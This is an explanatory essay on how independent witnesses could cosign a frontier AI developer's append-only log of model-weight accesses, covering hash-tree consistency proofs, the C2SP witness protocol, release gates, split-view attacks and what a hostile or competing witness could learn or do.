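# Choosing independent witnesses for a frontier AI developer's access log

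## What a witness to an access log does

An access log is an AI developer's record of every time a person or program reads, copies, moves or decrypts the weights of one of its models. A witness is an outside body that checks, each time the log grows, that the developer has only added to it, and then signs a short, dated statement confirming this. The technique comes from transparency logs, which engineers first built to monitor the issuers of website certificates and the publishers of software. As of December 2026, no frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability) publicly runs an access log with outside witnesses, so the practical experience comes from website certificates and software publishing.

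Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, concentrates on them because they combine all the costly ingredients of a model in one place. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. To run a stolen copy, a thief with its weights would have needed only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer could not have monitored the stolen copy or enforced its usage rules on it.

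Weights also lend themselves to logging better than most secrets do. Those of a frontier model fill terabytes, which makes copying harder to hide, and RAND observed that most uses do not require free read access to the whole set. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) draws the contrast with research know-how, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. No log could capture every access to that. For weights, a developer can at least try to route every request through a system that writes an entry: who asked, for which model, from which machine, with whose approval. A reader, meaning a body with permission to read the entries and look for suspicious access, can then ask why someone copied a model to an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. (Transparency-log engineers call this role a monitor.)

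The log sits on the developer's own machines, so an intruder with administrator rights over the logging system can delete the entry that records the theft. So can an insider, or managers who would rather not disclose an incident. Such intruders are a realistic prospect. The Financial Times reported, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on RAND's five-level security scale.

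Logging software often links entries together with hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can in practice find two different inputs that produce the same value. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, changing an old entry breaks every later link. But whoever controls the storage can recompute all the links after making the change. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of AI-assisted data work, concedes this and proposes lodging the latest hash with someone outside. A witness holds that hash and also checks each new hash against the last.

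### The hash tree and the consistency proof

To make that check cheap, transparency logs arrange the hashes in a tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, define it as follows. The log hashes each entry with a zero byte in front, which gives the leaves. It then hashes the leaves together in pairs, with a one byte in front, and repeats this upwards until a single hash, the root, remains. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off an inner hash as an entry. Where the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below it. With seven entries, four go left and three go right:

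```
                    h0123456
                  /          \
            h0123              h456
           /     \            /    \
        h01       h23      h45      h6
       /   \     /   \    /   \      |
      h0   h1   h2   h3  h4   h5     |
      |    |    |    |   |    |      |
      e0   e1   e2   e3  e4   e5     e6
```

Here e0 to e6 are the entries, h2 is the hash of e2, h23 is the hash of h2 and h3 together, and so on. A change of one character in e2 alters h2, h23, h0123 and the root, so the root commits the developer to all seven entries. A checkpoint is a short statement that contains the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash, followed by the log's signature. (Machine-learning engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a model's weights, which is a different thing.)

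Suppose a witness last saw the log when it had four entries and stored the tree's root, h0123. The log now has seven entries. As a consistency proof, the log sends one hash, h456. The witness hashes h0123 together with h456 and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries have not changed. If an intruder had replaced e2, the left branch of the new tree would have a different hash, and the intruder could not find a substitute for h456 that produced the new root when hashed with h0123.

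Other starting points need a few more hashes. If the witness last saw three entries, the log sends h2, h3, h01 and h456. The witness rebuilds the old root from h01 and h2, and the new root from all four. From six entries to seven, the proof is h45, h6 and h0123. Laurie and colleagues give the upper limit for a log of n entries as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The witness never receives an entry. The same tree also gives short proofs that a particular entry is present. For e3, the hashes h2, h01 and h456 are enough.

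### The protocol, step by step

The Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), in which engineers maintain open specifications, publishes the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. The Google team that maintains the company's certificate logs also runs test and staging witnesses that follow this specification. In April 2026, the team was still preparing a production witness.

The witness's operator first enters the log's name and public key by hand. After that the witness has to remember only one thing about each log, the latest checkpoint that it verified. Each new checkpoint then takes one request and one reply:

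1. The log sends the size of the checkpoint that the witness last signed, a consistency proof from that size, and the new checkpoint.
2. The witness looks up the log's name and verifies the log's signature on the new checkpoint.
3. It compares the old size in the request with its own record. At first contact the record is zero and the proof is empty.
4. It verifies the consistency proof.
5. It saves the new checkpoint as its latest.
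6. Only then does it return a cosignature, which is its own signature on the checkpoint together with the time of signing.

The witness must carry out the comparison and the save as one indivisible step. Otherwise, a witness whose record stands at four entries could receive two requests at almost the same moment, one for five entries and one for seven, and both would pass the check against four. If the witness saves and signs seven, then saves and signs five, its record has gone back from seven entries to five. An intruder could then present a different sixth and seventh entry and obtain a valid cosignature on them.

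When a check fails, the witness replies with an error code. What each failure would suggest in an access log is partly a matter of inference:

| Failed check | Reply | Likely cause in an access log |
|---|---|---|
| The witness does not know the log's name | 404 | The operator has not yet added the log |
| No signature verifies under a known key | 403 | An impostor, or a change of key that the developer did not announce |
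| The old size exceeds the new size | 400 | A faulty request, or an attempt to present a shortened log |
| The old size differs from the witness's record | 409, with the size on record | Usually a lost reply; the log builds a new proof and tries again |
| Same size, different root hash | 409 | Two versions of the log exist |
| The consistency proof does not verify | 422 | A software fault or a rewritten history |

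In every case the witness withholds its cosignature. The specification adds only that the witness may keep the failed request if the log's signature was valid, since the request could be evidence of misbehaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on the failure. Two checkpoints of the same size with different roots, both signed with the log's key, prove that someone with that key produced two histories. A failed proof alone is weaker evidence, since the log may have sent the wrong hashes by mistake.

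The protocol doesn't require the witness to keep the evidence or tell anyone about it. This may be acceptable for public logs, because many outsiders watch them. An access log would have few watchers, so the agreement between developer and witness would have to specify whom the witness contacts, how soon, and what it hands over.

### How cosigning obstructs a split view

A consistency proof does not stop a log from branching into two versions. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can evade their auditing by showing different versions to different parties, an attack known as a split view, and they leave the solution to others.

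Suppose a log has four entries that everyone has seen. An intruder wants to copy the weights, but the system that holds them refuses any request that is not in the log. The intruder builds a version whose fifth entry records the copying and shows it only to that system. The reader receives another version, whose fifth entry is a routine backup. Both versions extend the same four entries, so a consistency proof from size four verifies for each, and neither the storage system nor the reader has any sign that something is wrong.

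Now suppose both of them require a cosignature from the same honest witness. The intruder submits the first version at five entries, and the witness signs it. The second version has the same size but a different root, so the witness refuses to sign it. Padding the second version to six entries does not help, because no valid proof connects the root that the witness stored to the new one. The intruder therefore cannot get the weights without leaving the entry where the reader can find it.

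With several witnesses, an intruder could create a split view by sending one version of the log to half of them and a different version to the rest, and every witness would sign in good faith. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, an introduction by the engineers behind one witness network, explains that one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but detecting split views takes a set of them. The parties who rely on the log then need a quorum, a rule about how many cosignatures, or which combination, a checkpoint must carry before they accept it.

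In a less noticeable version of the attack, the intruder shows the reader a genuine but old checkpoint and withholds everything added since. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* lists this problem as unresolved. Readers may need more cosignatures than other users of the log, and the protocol's maintainers have not decided how readers should get them. In the meantime, the date on the cosignature helps. A witness that has signed a log of seven entries will not put a new date on a log of four, so a reader who requires a cosignature from the past hour, by a witness that the storage system also relies on, will notice when none arrives.

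### What a witness asserts by cosigning

Under the companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the witness states only that, as of the given time, the largest consistent tree it has observed for the named log has the given root hash.

In *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a message to the mailing list of the Sigsum transparency-log project, Niels Möller asked what a witness's first cosignature could mean, with no history behind it. He tentatively answered that it describes the state of the witness more than that of the log, because the witness now holds what it needs to catch later tampering. In a follow-up, he split a dated cosignature into three claims about what that one witness has seen and signed: the witness has seen this tree published by this log, the tree is the most recent one it has seen, and the tree includes every entry it has ever cosigned for this log.

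If a developer appoints a witness to a log already in use, the witness cannot vouch for what happened to the log before it started. If it starts in June, for example, the developer or an intruder could change or remove May's entries just before the first cosignature. From the second cosignature onward, the witness attests that nobody has changed or removed the entries its earlier cosignatures covered.

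A witness does not attest that the log records every access. Someone who reads the weights from a server's memory, or from a backup that the logging system does not cover, leaves no entry, and an honest witness will still sign the next checkpoint. *AuditWeave* has the same limit because its design assumes honest recording at the moment of capture. The witness also does not attest that any access was legitimate. transparency.dev gives the example of a log of device firmware, where a witness cannot tell whether the firmware in the log is genuine. A perfectly cosigned access log could contain a plain record of a theft, which would help only if someone read it.

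Witnesses can promise more than the minimum. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a witness's operator to attach further statements to its signature, such as that it has kept a full copy of the log, provided that it announces them separately and that each key always stands for the same set of statements. The developer cannot add such statements on a witness's behalf. If the developer writes extra lines into a checkpoint, a signature in the older format covers them, but this does not mean the witness endorses them. A signature in the newer, quantum-resistant format, which the specification recommends for new deployments, does not cover them.

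### Where the idea came from

Witness cosigning took its present shape in a 2015 paper by Syta, Tamas and colleagues. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* addresses the risk to the secret keys of internet authorities such as time servers, certificate issuers and software update services. A spy agency that stole or extorted such a key could sign a doctored update for one victim, and nobody else would see it. Under the paper's protocol, CoSi, the victim's device rejects any statement that lacks enough witnesses' signatures. The attacker must therefore also obtain the keys of that many witnesses or show the forgery to an honest one. This can deter an attacker who depends on secrecy even if the witnesses can't recognise a forgery, because the forgery is no longer secret once an honest witness has seen it.

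In CoSi's threat model, the authority may be malicious and colluding with some of its witnesses, and the attacker may control the victim's entire internet connection, so the victim's device must be able to check the signatures offline. A device that requires f + 1 cosignatures gets at least one from an honest witness if the attacker controls no more than f witnesses. This guarantees exposure but, according to a footnote in the paper, it does not rule out a split view, in which separate groups of honest witnesses sign diverging histories. Preventing that takes a larger quorum. CoSi also does not protect against an authority that stops asking for signatures. For an access log, the authority is the developer, or whoever has taken over its logging system.

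Much of the paper deals with scale. Each witness i has a secret number xᵢ and publishes Xᵢ = G^xᵢ, where G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which recovering the exponent is infeasible. To sign a statement S, each witness picks a random vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = G^vᵢ. The authority multiplies these values into V and hashes V with S to get a challenge c. Each witness answers with rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the authority adds the answers up to r. Anyone can then multiply the public keys into X and check that G^r · X^c = V, because the terms in c·xᵢ cancel. The pair (c, r) is a single signature of under 100 bytes when nearly all witnesses take part. When some are missing, the authority adds a list or bitmap showing which ones signed. To spread the work, CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree, and each combines the values from those below it before passing them up.

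Syta and colleagues tested this with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, adding a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between any two witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a round of signing took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log server took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work. One team ran all the witnesses in one laboratory, so the timings reflect computing time and network delay but don't show how hard it would be to recruit thousands of organisations.

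An access log does not need thousands of witnesses. In the same experiments, collecting separate signatures, as the C2SP protocol does, was faster for small groups and became impractical only beyond about 256 witnesses. A developer might appoint only a handful, and the difficulty lies in choosing them. In CoSi, the authority chooses the witnesses and publishes a list, which the researchers expected to stay valid for three years or more. They also warned against letting anyone join, since an attacker could then enrol any number of fake witnesses. A few poor choices would matter far more in a group of five, where each witness provides a fifth of the protection, than in a group of 8,000.

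## Deciding what job each witness is given

A developer can ask an outside body to cosign checkpoints without seeing the entries, to read the entries and look for suspicious access, or to hold a vote in a release gate. A release gate prevents weights from being decrypted or released until the developer has logged the request and enough witnesses have cosigned. These jobs are easy to confuse because they all involve checking the same log, but they require different skills and give the outside body very different amounts of power. A university computing department might run an excellent cosigning server but have nobody who could recognise a suspicious copy of a model.

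### What each job involves

A body that only cosigns receives a checkpoint and a consistency proof, which the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* caps at 63 hashes. In the 2025 FOSDEM talk *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency*, Niels Möller explained that a witness needs little storage, processing power or bandwidth and can serve many logs at once, but must run securely and reliably. The server answers automatically, within seconds, because the log is waiting for its response. Its operator needs engineers who can protect a signing key and repair an outage at night, but they don't need to know anything about AI. If a check fails, the server withholds its cosignature, and a person should then pass the evidence to whomever the agreement names.

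Mih (2026) proposes an internet standard for logs that an organisation keeps of its own activity. It allows the witness an even smaller job, which is to keep each checkpoint without countersigning it. The saved checkpoints can later reveal that the log was rewritten, but without a countersignature a release gate has nothing to check.

Reading takes far more judgement, because a reader downloads every entry and has to decide whether each access was proper. As Möller pointed out in the FOSDEM talk, the owner of a signing key knows what it should have signed, while an outsider can check only claims that are open to outside verification. In an access log, the people who know which accesses were proper work for the developer, so an outside reader needs the approvals as well as the entries. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026)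 proposes an audit trail that stores approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events. The proposal doesn't use outside witnesses, but keeping these records together would also let an outside reader match the copying of a model to the manager who authorised it.

Reading the log requires security analysts who know the developer's systems, and some entries require them at any hour. At a steady ten gigabits per second, two terabytes of weights would leave a building in about 27 minutes, so a reader who checks the log weekly could only report the loss. The reader also needs a way to act on a bad entry. For website certificates, Laurie and colleagues leave this to existing business mechanisms, such as revoking the certificate or removing its issuer from the lists that browsers trust. Nobody can revoke stolen weights, so the agreement would have to give the reader a power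 in advance, such as the right to have a server disconnected, and a contact outside the team whose accesses are in question.

An organization with a vote in the gate holds part of the key that decrypts the weights. It receives each request with proof that the request is in the log, and refuses the request if the proof fails. Enough refusals stop the developer's work. Its server must answer whenever a model needs loading. The operator needs the same skills as a cosigning witness, but a break-in would do more harm because a thief could use its part of the key.

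### Who insists on the cosignatures

A cosignature matters only if someone refuses to proceed without it. Transparency-log engineers call this the relying party. For website certificates, it is the browser, which rejects certificates without proof of logging. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) proposes a new kind of certificate that is a closer parallel to an access log. Each issuer keeps a log of the certificates it issues, outside cosigners check that log, and the browser carries a list of the cosigners it trusts. Browsers would reject certificates that lacked the required cosignatures.

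For an access log, the nearest equivalent to a browser is a key-management system, the software that holds a company's encryption keys and releases them on request. It could require enough cosignatures on every request before unlocking a model. But the developer runs it, and an intruder who can alter the log may be able to alter this rule too.

Other relying parties would sit outside the developer's systems and check at intervals. A regulator could require a newly cosigned checkpoint every day and make the developer explain any gap. An insurer could make unbroken cosignatures a condition of cover against theft. The witnesses could report gaps directly to the board rather than to the managers who run the log. These roles are analogous to the browser's. None of these bodies could stop a theft in progress, but an intruder in the developer's network could not disable their checks.

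Ojewale and colleagues say accountability requires identifiable actors, some way to question them, and the possibility of consequences. If no relying party exists, every witness could stop signing for a month and the developer's work would go on as before.

### How a release gate works

If someone holds both an encrypted file and its key, nobody else can tell whether she has decrypted it. In *Making Decryption Accountable*, Ryan (2017) therefore locks the key inside a hardware device that will use it only for requests in an append-only log. For an AI developer, the device would probably hold the key to a second, short key that unlocks the weights, since a small device cannot process terabytes. Loading a model would then take the following steps. Step 4, which brings in the witnesses, is an addition to Ryan's protocol.

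1. The developer's system asks the gate for H, the root hash of the log as the gate last saw it.
2. It enters the request, R, in the log.
3. It obtains the new root hash, H′, with a proof that R is in the log and a consistency proof from H to H′.
4. It collects cosignatures on the new checkpoint.
5. It sends everything to the gate, which verifies the proofs and counts the cosignatures.
6. If all is in order, the gate decrypts the short key and replaces H with H′.

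Ryan's checks don't require R to be a new entry. This is harmless for a private message, because a second decryption reveals nothing more. With model weights, an intruder could reuse the entry from a legitimate load on Monday to decrypt the model again on Friday for a different machine, without adding anything to the log. A gate for weights should therefore reject any entry it has already accepted, and encrypt its output for the machine named in the entry.

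Ryan wrote for people whose data others can decrypt, such as citizens whose communications the police may read. These people have their own reason to read the log. An AI developer both owns the weights and makes the requests, so it has to appoint someone else to read the log.

The design also depends heavily on one device, which Ryan suggested could be manufactured by an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect. In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) divide the key among n trustees, any m of which can decrypt together. Each trustee stores only the latest root hash, its share of the key and a signing key. The trustees might be programs run by charities or foundations, or dedicated security chips.

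Cheval and colleagues used ProVerif, an automatic checker for security protocols, to prove that if a secret has leaked and its owner can open and verify the log, the owner will find the decryption request there. The proof holds even if whoever keeps the log is malicious, but it assumes that the trustees behave correctly. If m of them colluded with someone who had the encrypted files, they could decrypt the weights without leaving a log entry. Witnesses that only cosign could not do this because they hold no part of the key.

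Parts of such a gate already exist. Severinsen's thesis on accountable decryption includes a prototype built on Intel's SGX, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* describes a full system, also based on isolated hardware, that completed a decryption in about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the log.

*TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* (Möller, 2026) presents a tool for the TKey, a USB security device. The tool signs a file only after verifying that the file's hash is in a log with the required cosignatures, which takes 20 seconds or more. It doesn't decrypt files, but a key-management system could require its signature before unlocking a model. This would suit older systems that can verify a signature but not a proof of logging, which is what Möller designed the tool for. The device derives its signing key partly from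 the list of witnesses and the quorum rule, so nobody can drop a witness without changing the key. It can't yet prove to outsiders that a given key belongs to a genuine TKey running this program, and an access log would need that proof.

A gate controls only decryption, so it would not stop an administrator with shell access (direct command-line control of a server) from copying weights out of memory. A poster by Möller lists shell access among the possible uses of Sigsum, along with "break-glass" emergency access, in which staff may open protected data in a crisis but cannot hide having done so. A developer could also make the servers that hold decrypted weights refuse any shell session that is not in the log.

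### Blocking an access or raising an alarm

Sigsum is designed for detection. Möller conceded in the FOSDEM talk that this is a little counterintuitive, since an attacker who logs a malicious software update can still harm the people who install it. Late discovery of a bad update is still useful because the publisher can stop using the stolen key and issue a clean version. But a developer can't take back copied weights, which is the main argument for blocking access in advance.

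But a gate that checks only for logging will still release the weights to a thief who has stolen an employee's credentials and logs the request. Ryan says that the protocol guarantees only that users can detect decryptions, and leaves who may request one to separate access controls. To stop an access that is logged but improper, somebody has to read the request and approve it before the weights move. People could do this for rare and dangerous requests, such as sending a whole model to a new site, but could hardly do it each time a server restarts.

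Blocking also makes the developer dependent on other organisations' servers. Syta and colleagues thought authorities were unlikely to adopt cosigning if an absent witness could delay their work. CoSi therefore lets signing continue without absent witnesses, and each verifier decides whether enough witnesses took part. A release gate is one such verifier, so any witness whose cosignature it requires has a veto, even if the developer meant that witness only to cosign.

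Suppose such a witness goes offline for six hours. Servers already answering users keep running, because the weights are in memory. The developer can't add servers, restart those that crash or switch to a new model. A training run can keep saving copies of its weights, since encrypting them needs only the public key. If a hardware fault then forces the run to reload a saved copy, its processors sit idle until the witness is back online.

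A standing permission would reduce this problem. One cosigned entry could allow a named group of servers to reload a named model for 24 hours, but the log would no longer show each load. An emergency override is more dangerous, because an intruder could cut the connection to the witnesses to use it. It would need separate keys, divided among several people, and an alarm that reaches the reader by another route.

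Even when every witness is working, cosigning takes time. In an early version of Sigsum's design, witnesses collected new checkpoints at least once a minute, and a cosigned checkpoint could take five to ten minutes to appear. Under the C2SP protocol, the witness instead replies directly to the log's request. Syta and colleagues considered cosigning better suited to periodic batches than to large numbers of urgent individual requests. For an access log, this is a reason to gate the loading of a model rather than each later use of it.

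### Separate signatures for "seen" and "validated"

A witness that serves as a gate has to answer within seconds, but careful reading may take hours. Syta and colleagues faced the same problem with software updates, where a witness might want to rebuild a program from its source code before signing. They suggested that the authority set a time limit, after which a witness that hasn't finished may "cosign anyway", continue checking, and raise an alarm if the check eventually fails. They admitted that this weakens the protection, since some errors would be found only after the statement was in use. To record the difference, they proposed that the authority collect two signatures in parallel, one attesting that the witness has seen the statement and another that the witness has validated it. A witness that cannot finish in time gives only the first.

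In an access log, the cosigning witnesses would attest "seen", and a reader who had compared the entries with the approvals would attest "validated". A gate could accept "seen" for routine loads and require "validated" before anyone exports a model. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows additional statements, including ones that certify the content of entries, so this arrangement would fit the existing format.

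The form of the alarm and the meaning of "validated" both need settling in advance. The alarm has to be a separate message, because a missing "validated" signature might mean either that the reader is busy or that the reader has found a theft. A checkpoint covers every entry since the log began, so if "validated" meant that all of them were proper, one doubtful entry would prevent the reader from signing any later checkpoint. It would be more workable for "validated" to mean that the reader has examined every entry up to that point and reported those it doubts.

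### Showing the reader the same log

All of this fails if the reader receives a different log from the one the gate and the witnesses see, or an out-of-date copy of it. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves this gap open but mentions two possible remedies. The log could gather extra cosignatures in the background and pass them to readers, or, if it can't, witnesses could deal with readers directly. Any solution must avoid overburdening the witnesses.

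The extra cosignatures matter because a cosignature connects the relying party's view to the reader's only if the two rely on some of the same witnesses, as Niels Möller (2022) described on the Sigsum mailing list. Suppose there are five witnesses, and the gate and the reader each require three cosignatures. At least one witness must then have signed for both, but if that witness is dishonest, it can sign both versions. If the reader requires all five, an attacker has to corrupt all three witnesses that signed for the gate.

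A mirror is another way to close the gap. Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Mirrors*, a mirror stores a copy of the log and cosigns a checkpoint only after it has saved all the entries and made them available. If the gate requires a mirror's cosignature, an outside party has the entry for each access before the weights move, and the reader can fetch it from the mirror without asking the developer. The specification has mirrors publish their copies, which would not suit an access log. But a mirror only needs to hash and store the entries, so the developer could encrypt them for the reader first and restrict who may download them.

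The reader of an access log can also query the gate to check which log it is following, which is impractical on the web because there are so many browsers. Ryan gave the device a second function for this purpose. It accepts a fresh, unpredictable value v and returns its signature on v together with its current root hash. The value might combine random numbers from several users, or the date with that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. The reader then checks that the signed hash is consistent with its own copy of the log. If there are several gates or trustees, the reader would have to query each of them.

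An intruder could still keep the reader from reaching the log or the gate. Ryan advises users who are denied access to assume that the agreement on accountability has broken down. An AI developer's contract could set a time limit, perhaps an hour, after which the reader treats silence as a suspected theft.

The table lists the jobs, giving mirroring its own row and separating gate votes cast by a program from those that need a person's judgement.

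| Job | What the body receives | Power over the developer | Skills and staff | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosigning | Checkpoints and consistency proofs | None, unless a relying party insists on its cosignature | Secure server operation; engineers on call | Seconds |
| Mirroring | All entries, possibly encrypted | As for cosigning; can also supply entries that the developer withholds | As for cosigning, plus storage of confidential records | Seconds to minutes |
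| Reading | All entries and the approvals behind them | To ask questions and raise an alarm, plus any powers in the contract | Security analysts who know the developer's systems, some on call at all hours | Minutes for bulk copying, longer for routine entries |
| Automatic gate vote | Each request, with proofs that it is in the log | To help stop a model from loading; with enough other trustees, to decrypt weights in secret | Secure server operation at all hours; protection of a key share | Seconds |
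| Gate vote with human approval | Each request and the reasons for it | To refuse a particular access | Analysts with authority to decide, available at all hours | Minutes to hours |

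## What a hostile or competing witness can learn and do

A witness might want to steal the developer's weights, or might be a rival hoping to release a comparable model first. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists state-sponsored groups and competitors as the main suspects for model theft when developers give outside evaluators access. The paper draws on workshops organised by RUSI, a British defence institute, and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Evaluators can at least query a model, and some see its weights, but a witness that only cosigns the log can do neither. It sees the log's size, when the log grows and a few hashes. It can also stop responding, accuse the developer of tampering, and start conversations with the developer's engineers.

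### What the log's size and timing give away

Each request includes two log sizes, so a witness can work out how much the log has grown. In the example in the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log grows from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163, a gain of 149.

If a developer's access log usually grows by 300 entries an hour, and one Tuesday the rate jumps to 4,000 and stays there, a rival that has launched its own models would recognise that hundreds of servers are loading new weights. It could then bring forward an announcement or cut its prices that week. A witness could also infer when a training run has ended or failed, because a run that copies its weights to storage every two hours adds log entries at that interval until it stops.

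The developer can hide all this by publishing checkpoints on a fixed schedule and adding dummy entries until every hour contains exactly 5,000. A normal hour would then have 4,700 dummies and a busy one 1,000, and the witness could not tell the two apart. The log would grow by about 44 million entries a year, or under 9 GB at 200 bytes each. A consistency proof for a log of that size never needs more than 27 hashes.

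The limit has to exceed the number of entries the developer expects in its busiest hour. Raising it from 5,000 to 20,000 one week before a launch would reveal the increase in activity that the padding was supposed to hide, so the developer should raise it on dates fixed long in advance. Only the reader and the gate should be able to tell a dummy entry from a real one. The gate needs to reject dummies because an intruder could otherwise use one to unlock the weights and disguise the theft as padding.

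A release gate makes the schedule harder to keep, since no server can wait an hour to load a model. Fourteen entries every ten seconds would give about the same yearly total. But if a fault restarted 100 servers at once, the last would wait over a minute for its entry, unless one entry could cover the whole group.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, addresses a similar problem in a harder setting. It proposes a way for rival states to check each other's AI computing, and assumes that the state doing the checking also wants to steal the other's weights. Everything sent to the verifier passes through equipment that the inspected state controls, which can release it in batches or at random moments. An AI developer could put its own relay between the log and the witnesses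 to limit what they learn in the same way.

Even an honest witness can leak the log's size. The protocol authenticates requests only by checking the log's signature on the checkpoint, and a former witness still has old signed checkpoints. It could send one to a current witness, give the old size as zero, and read the log's latest size in the error reply, repeating this every hour for years. Padding makes the size uninformative, and the witnesses could also accept connections only from the developer's relay.

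### Guessing entries from their hashes

The hashes in a consistency proof usually cover many entries at once, but some cover only one. In the seven-entry tree shown earlier, which follows the example by Laurie and colleagues, the proof from three entries to seven includes h2 and h3, the hashes of the single entries e2 and e3, and the proof from six to seven includes h6, the hash of e6 alone. (In their explanation of the example, Laurie and colleagues call all of these "non-leaf nodes", which could mislead an engineer into thinking that proofs never expose a single entry.)

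Proofs include the hash of a single entry more often when the log publishes checkpoints more frequently. If the log issues a checkpoint after every entry, as it might to keep a release gate supplied with checkpoints, every proof includes the hash of the newest entry by itself.

A witness can recover a hashed log entry by guessing the entry, hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes, even though nobody can reverse the hash function itself. Access logs are repetitive enough for this to work. Suppose an entry records which of 200 employees loaded which of 20 models onto which of 500 servers, and at what second. For any given hour, that makes 7.2 billion possible entries. A modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so it could try them all quickly. The witness would then know who works with which model and where it runs, which would help it decide whom to bribe and which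 server to attack.

A hostile witness can also choose which hashes it receives. After a mismatch, the log builds its new proof from the size the witness reports, which may be false. If the log has seven entries, the witness could claim in turn to have last seen one, three and five, and the three proofs would give it the individual hashes of e1 to e6. The log should therefore store the last checkpoint that each witness cosigned and refuse to build a proof from an earlier one. An honest witness might need such a proof after restoring its server from a backup, but this should be rare enough for an engineer to handle by hand.

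The more thorough defence is to put a random value in every entry before hashing it. If the value is 16 bytes long, the witness has to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each guess at the rest of the entry, which would take about 10²¹ years at ten billion a second. The reader receives the value along with the entry and can check the hash as before. Each entry needs a fresh value from a good random generator. If the developer used the same value for every entry, anyone who learned it could go back to guessing the entries' contents.

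Dummy entries need random values as much as real ones do. Without them, identical dummies would have identical hashes, and a witness that learned to recognise those hashes could begin to tell the dummies from the real entries.

### Helping someone else show two versions

A witness can't create a split view alone, because every version of the log needs the log's signature and the witness doesn't have the key. It can help someone who has the key, such as an intruder in the developer's systems, by cosigning both versions. It can also put today's date on last week's checkpoint, so that a reader who relies on that date doesn't notice that the log has newer entries. The quorum determines how many such witnesses the gate and the reader can tolerate.

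Helping is risky for the witness. If it cosigns two checkpoints of the same size with different roots, its own signatures show that it broke its promise. Somebody has to see both checkpoints to detect this, so the gate should routinely pass its cosigned checkpoints to the reader.

Cankaya relies on a similar deterrent, borrowing the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary cheats only if its expected gain exceeds the probability of detection times the loss from being caught. An established company that answers to customers and regulators probably fits this description. An intelligence service might not, since it could keep the weights after being exposed and lose only a front organisation.

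### Accusations and silence

A witness might try to damage the developer by falsely accusing it of rewriting the log. Signatures give good protection against this, because proving that two versions exist requires two conflicting checkpoints signed by the log, and the witness can't forge the log's signature. Laurie and colleagues note that when a log fails an audit, the auditor generally holds signed proof of its misbehaviour. This also protects an honest log, because an accuser without that proof has little evidence.

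The witness could instead make the weaker claim that a consistency proof failed. The log signs the checkpoint in each request but not the accompanying proof, so a witness could alter one hash in the proof and blame the developer. The developer can respond with a valid proof between the same two checkpoints, for example those at four and seven entries, and anyone can check it.

If the accusation is true, no valid proof exists, and the reader can demonstrate the tampering to an outsider without revealing any entries. The reader computes the hashes of the new tree's left and right branches from its copy of the log, then shows the outsider those two hashes and the two signed checkpoints. Hashing the two together gives the new signed root, but the left hash doesn't match the old signed root, so the first four entries must have changed.

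Two conflicting signed histories do not show why the second was signed. A developer that restored its log from an old backup could sign a second history by accident, and an intruder with the log's key could do so on purpose. Cankaya makes a similar point about a failed hash check, which does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end by attributing the failure to error or to malice.

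Silence is much harder to judge. Suppose a witness reports that it heard nothing from the log between noon and six, but the developer insists that it sent a request every minute and got no reply. Either could be lying, or a network fault could have misled both. Neither has a signature from the other to prove its account, because a request that never arrived leaves no trace and the witness doesn't sign its refusals, which are ordinary web error codes. A rival acting as a witness could exploit this by announcing "maintenance" in the week of a launch. If the gate required that rival's cosignature, no new server could load the model. The developer could also cut off a witness at an awkward moment and blame the witness's server.

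The agreement could require witnesses to sign and date each refusal and give a reason, which would at least establish what was refused. When contact is missing, the best available evidence comes from comparing the witnesses' records. The developer sends each checkpoint to all the witnesses at once, and they tell one another which log sizes they have received. If four of five have a complete series, the fifth probably has a technical fault or is acting deliberately, though somebody may have cut its connection.

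| Complaint | What the complainant can show | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The log has two versions of the same size | Two checkpoints with different roots, both with the log's signature | Verify the signatures |
| The developer changed old entries | Two signed checkpoints of different sizes | Ask the developer for a valid consistency proof, or the reader for the hashes that show the change |
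| The witness refused to cosign | An unsigned error code, unless the agreement requires signed refusals | Repeat the request with an observer present |
| The log stopped contacting the witness, or the witness stopped answering | Its own records | Compare the other witnesses' records |
| Someone made an improper access | The entry, with a proof that it is in the log | Examine the approvals and question the staff |

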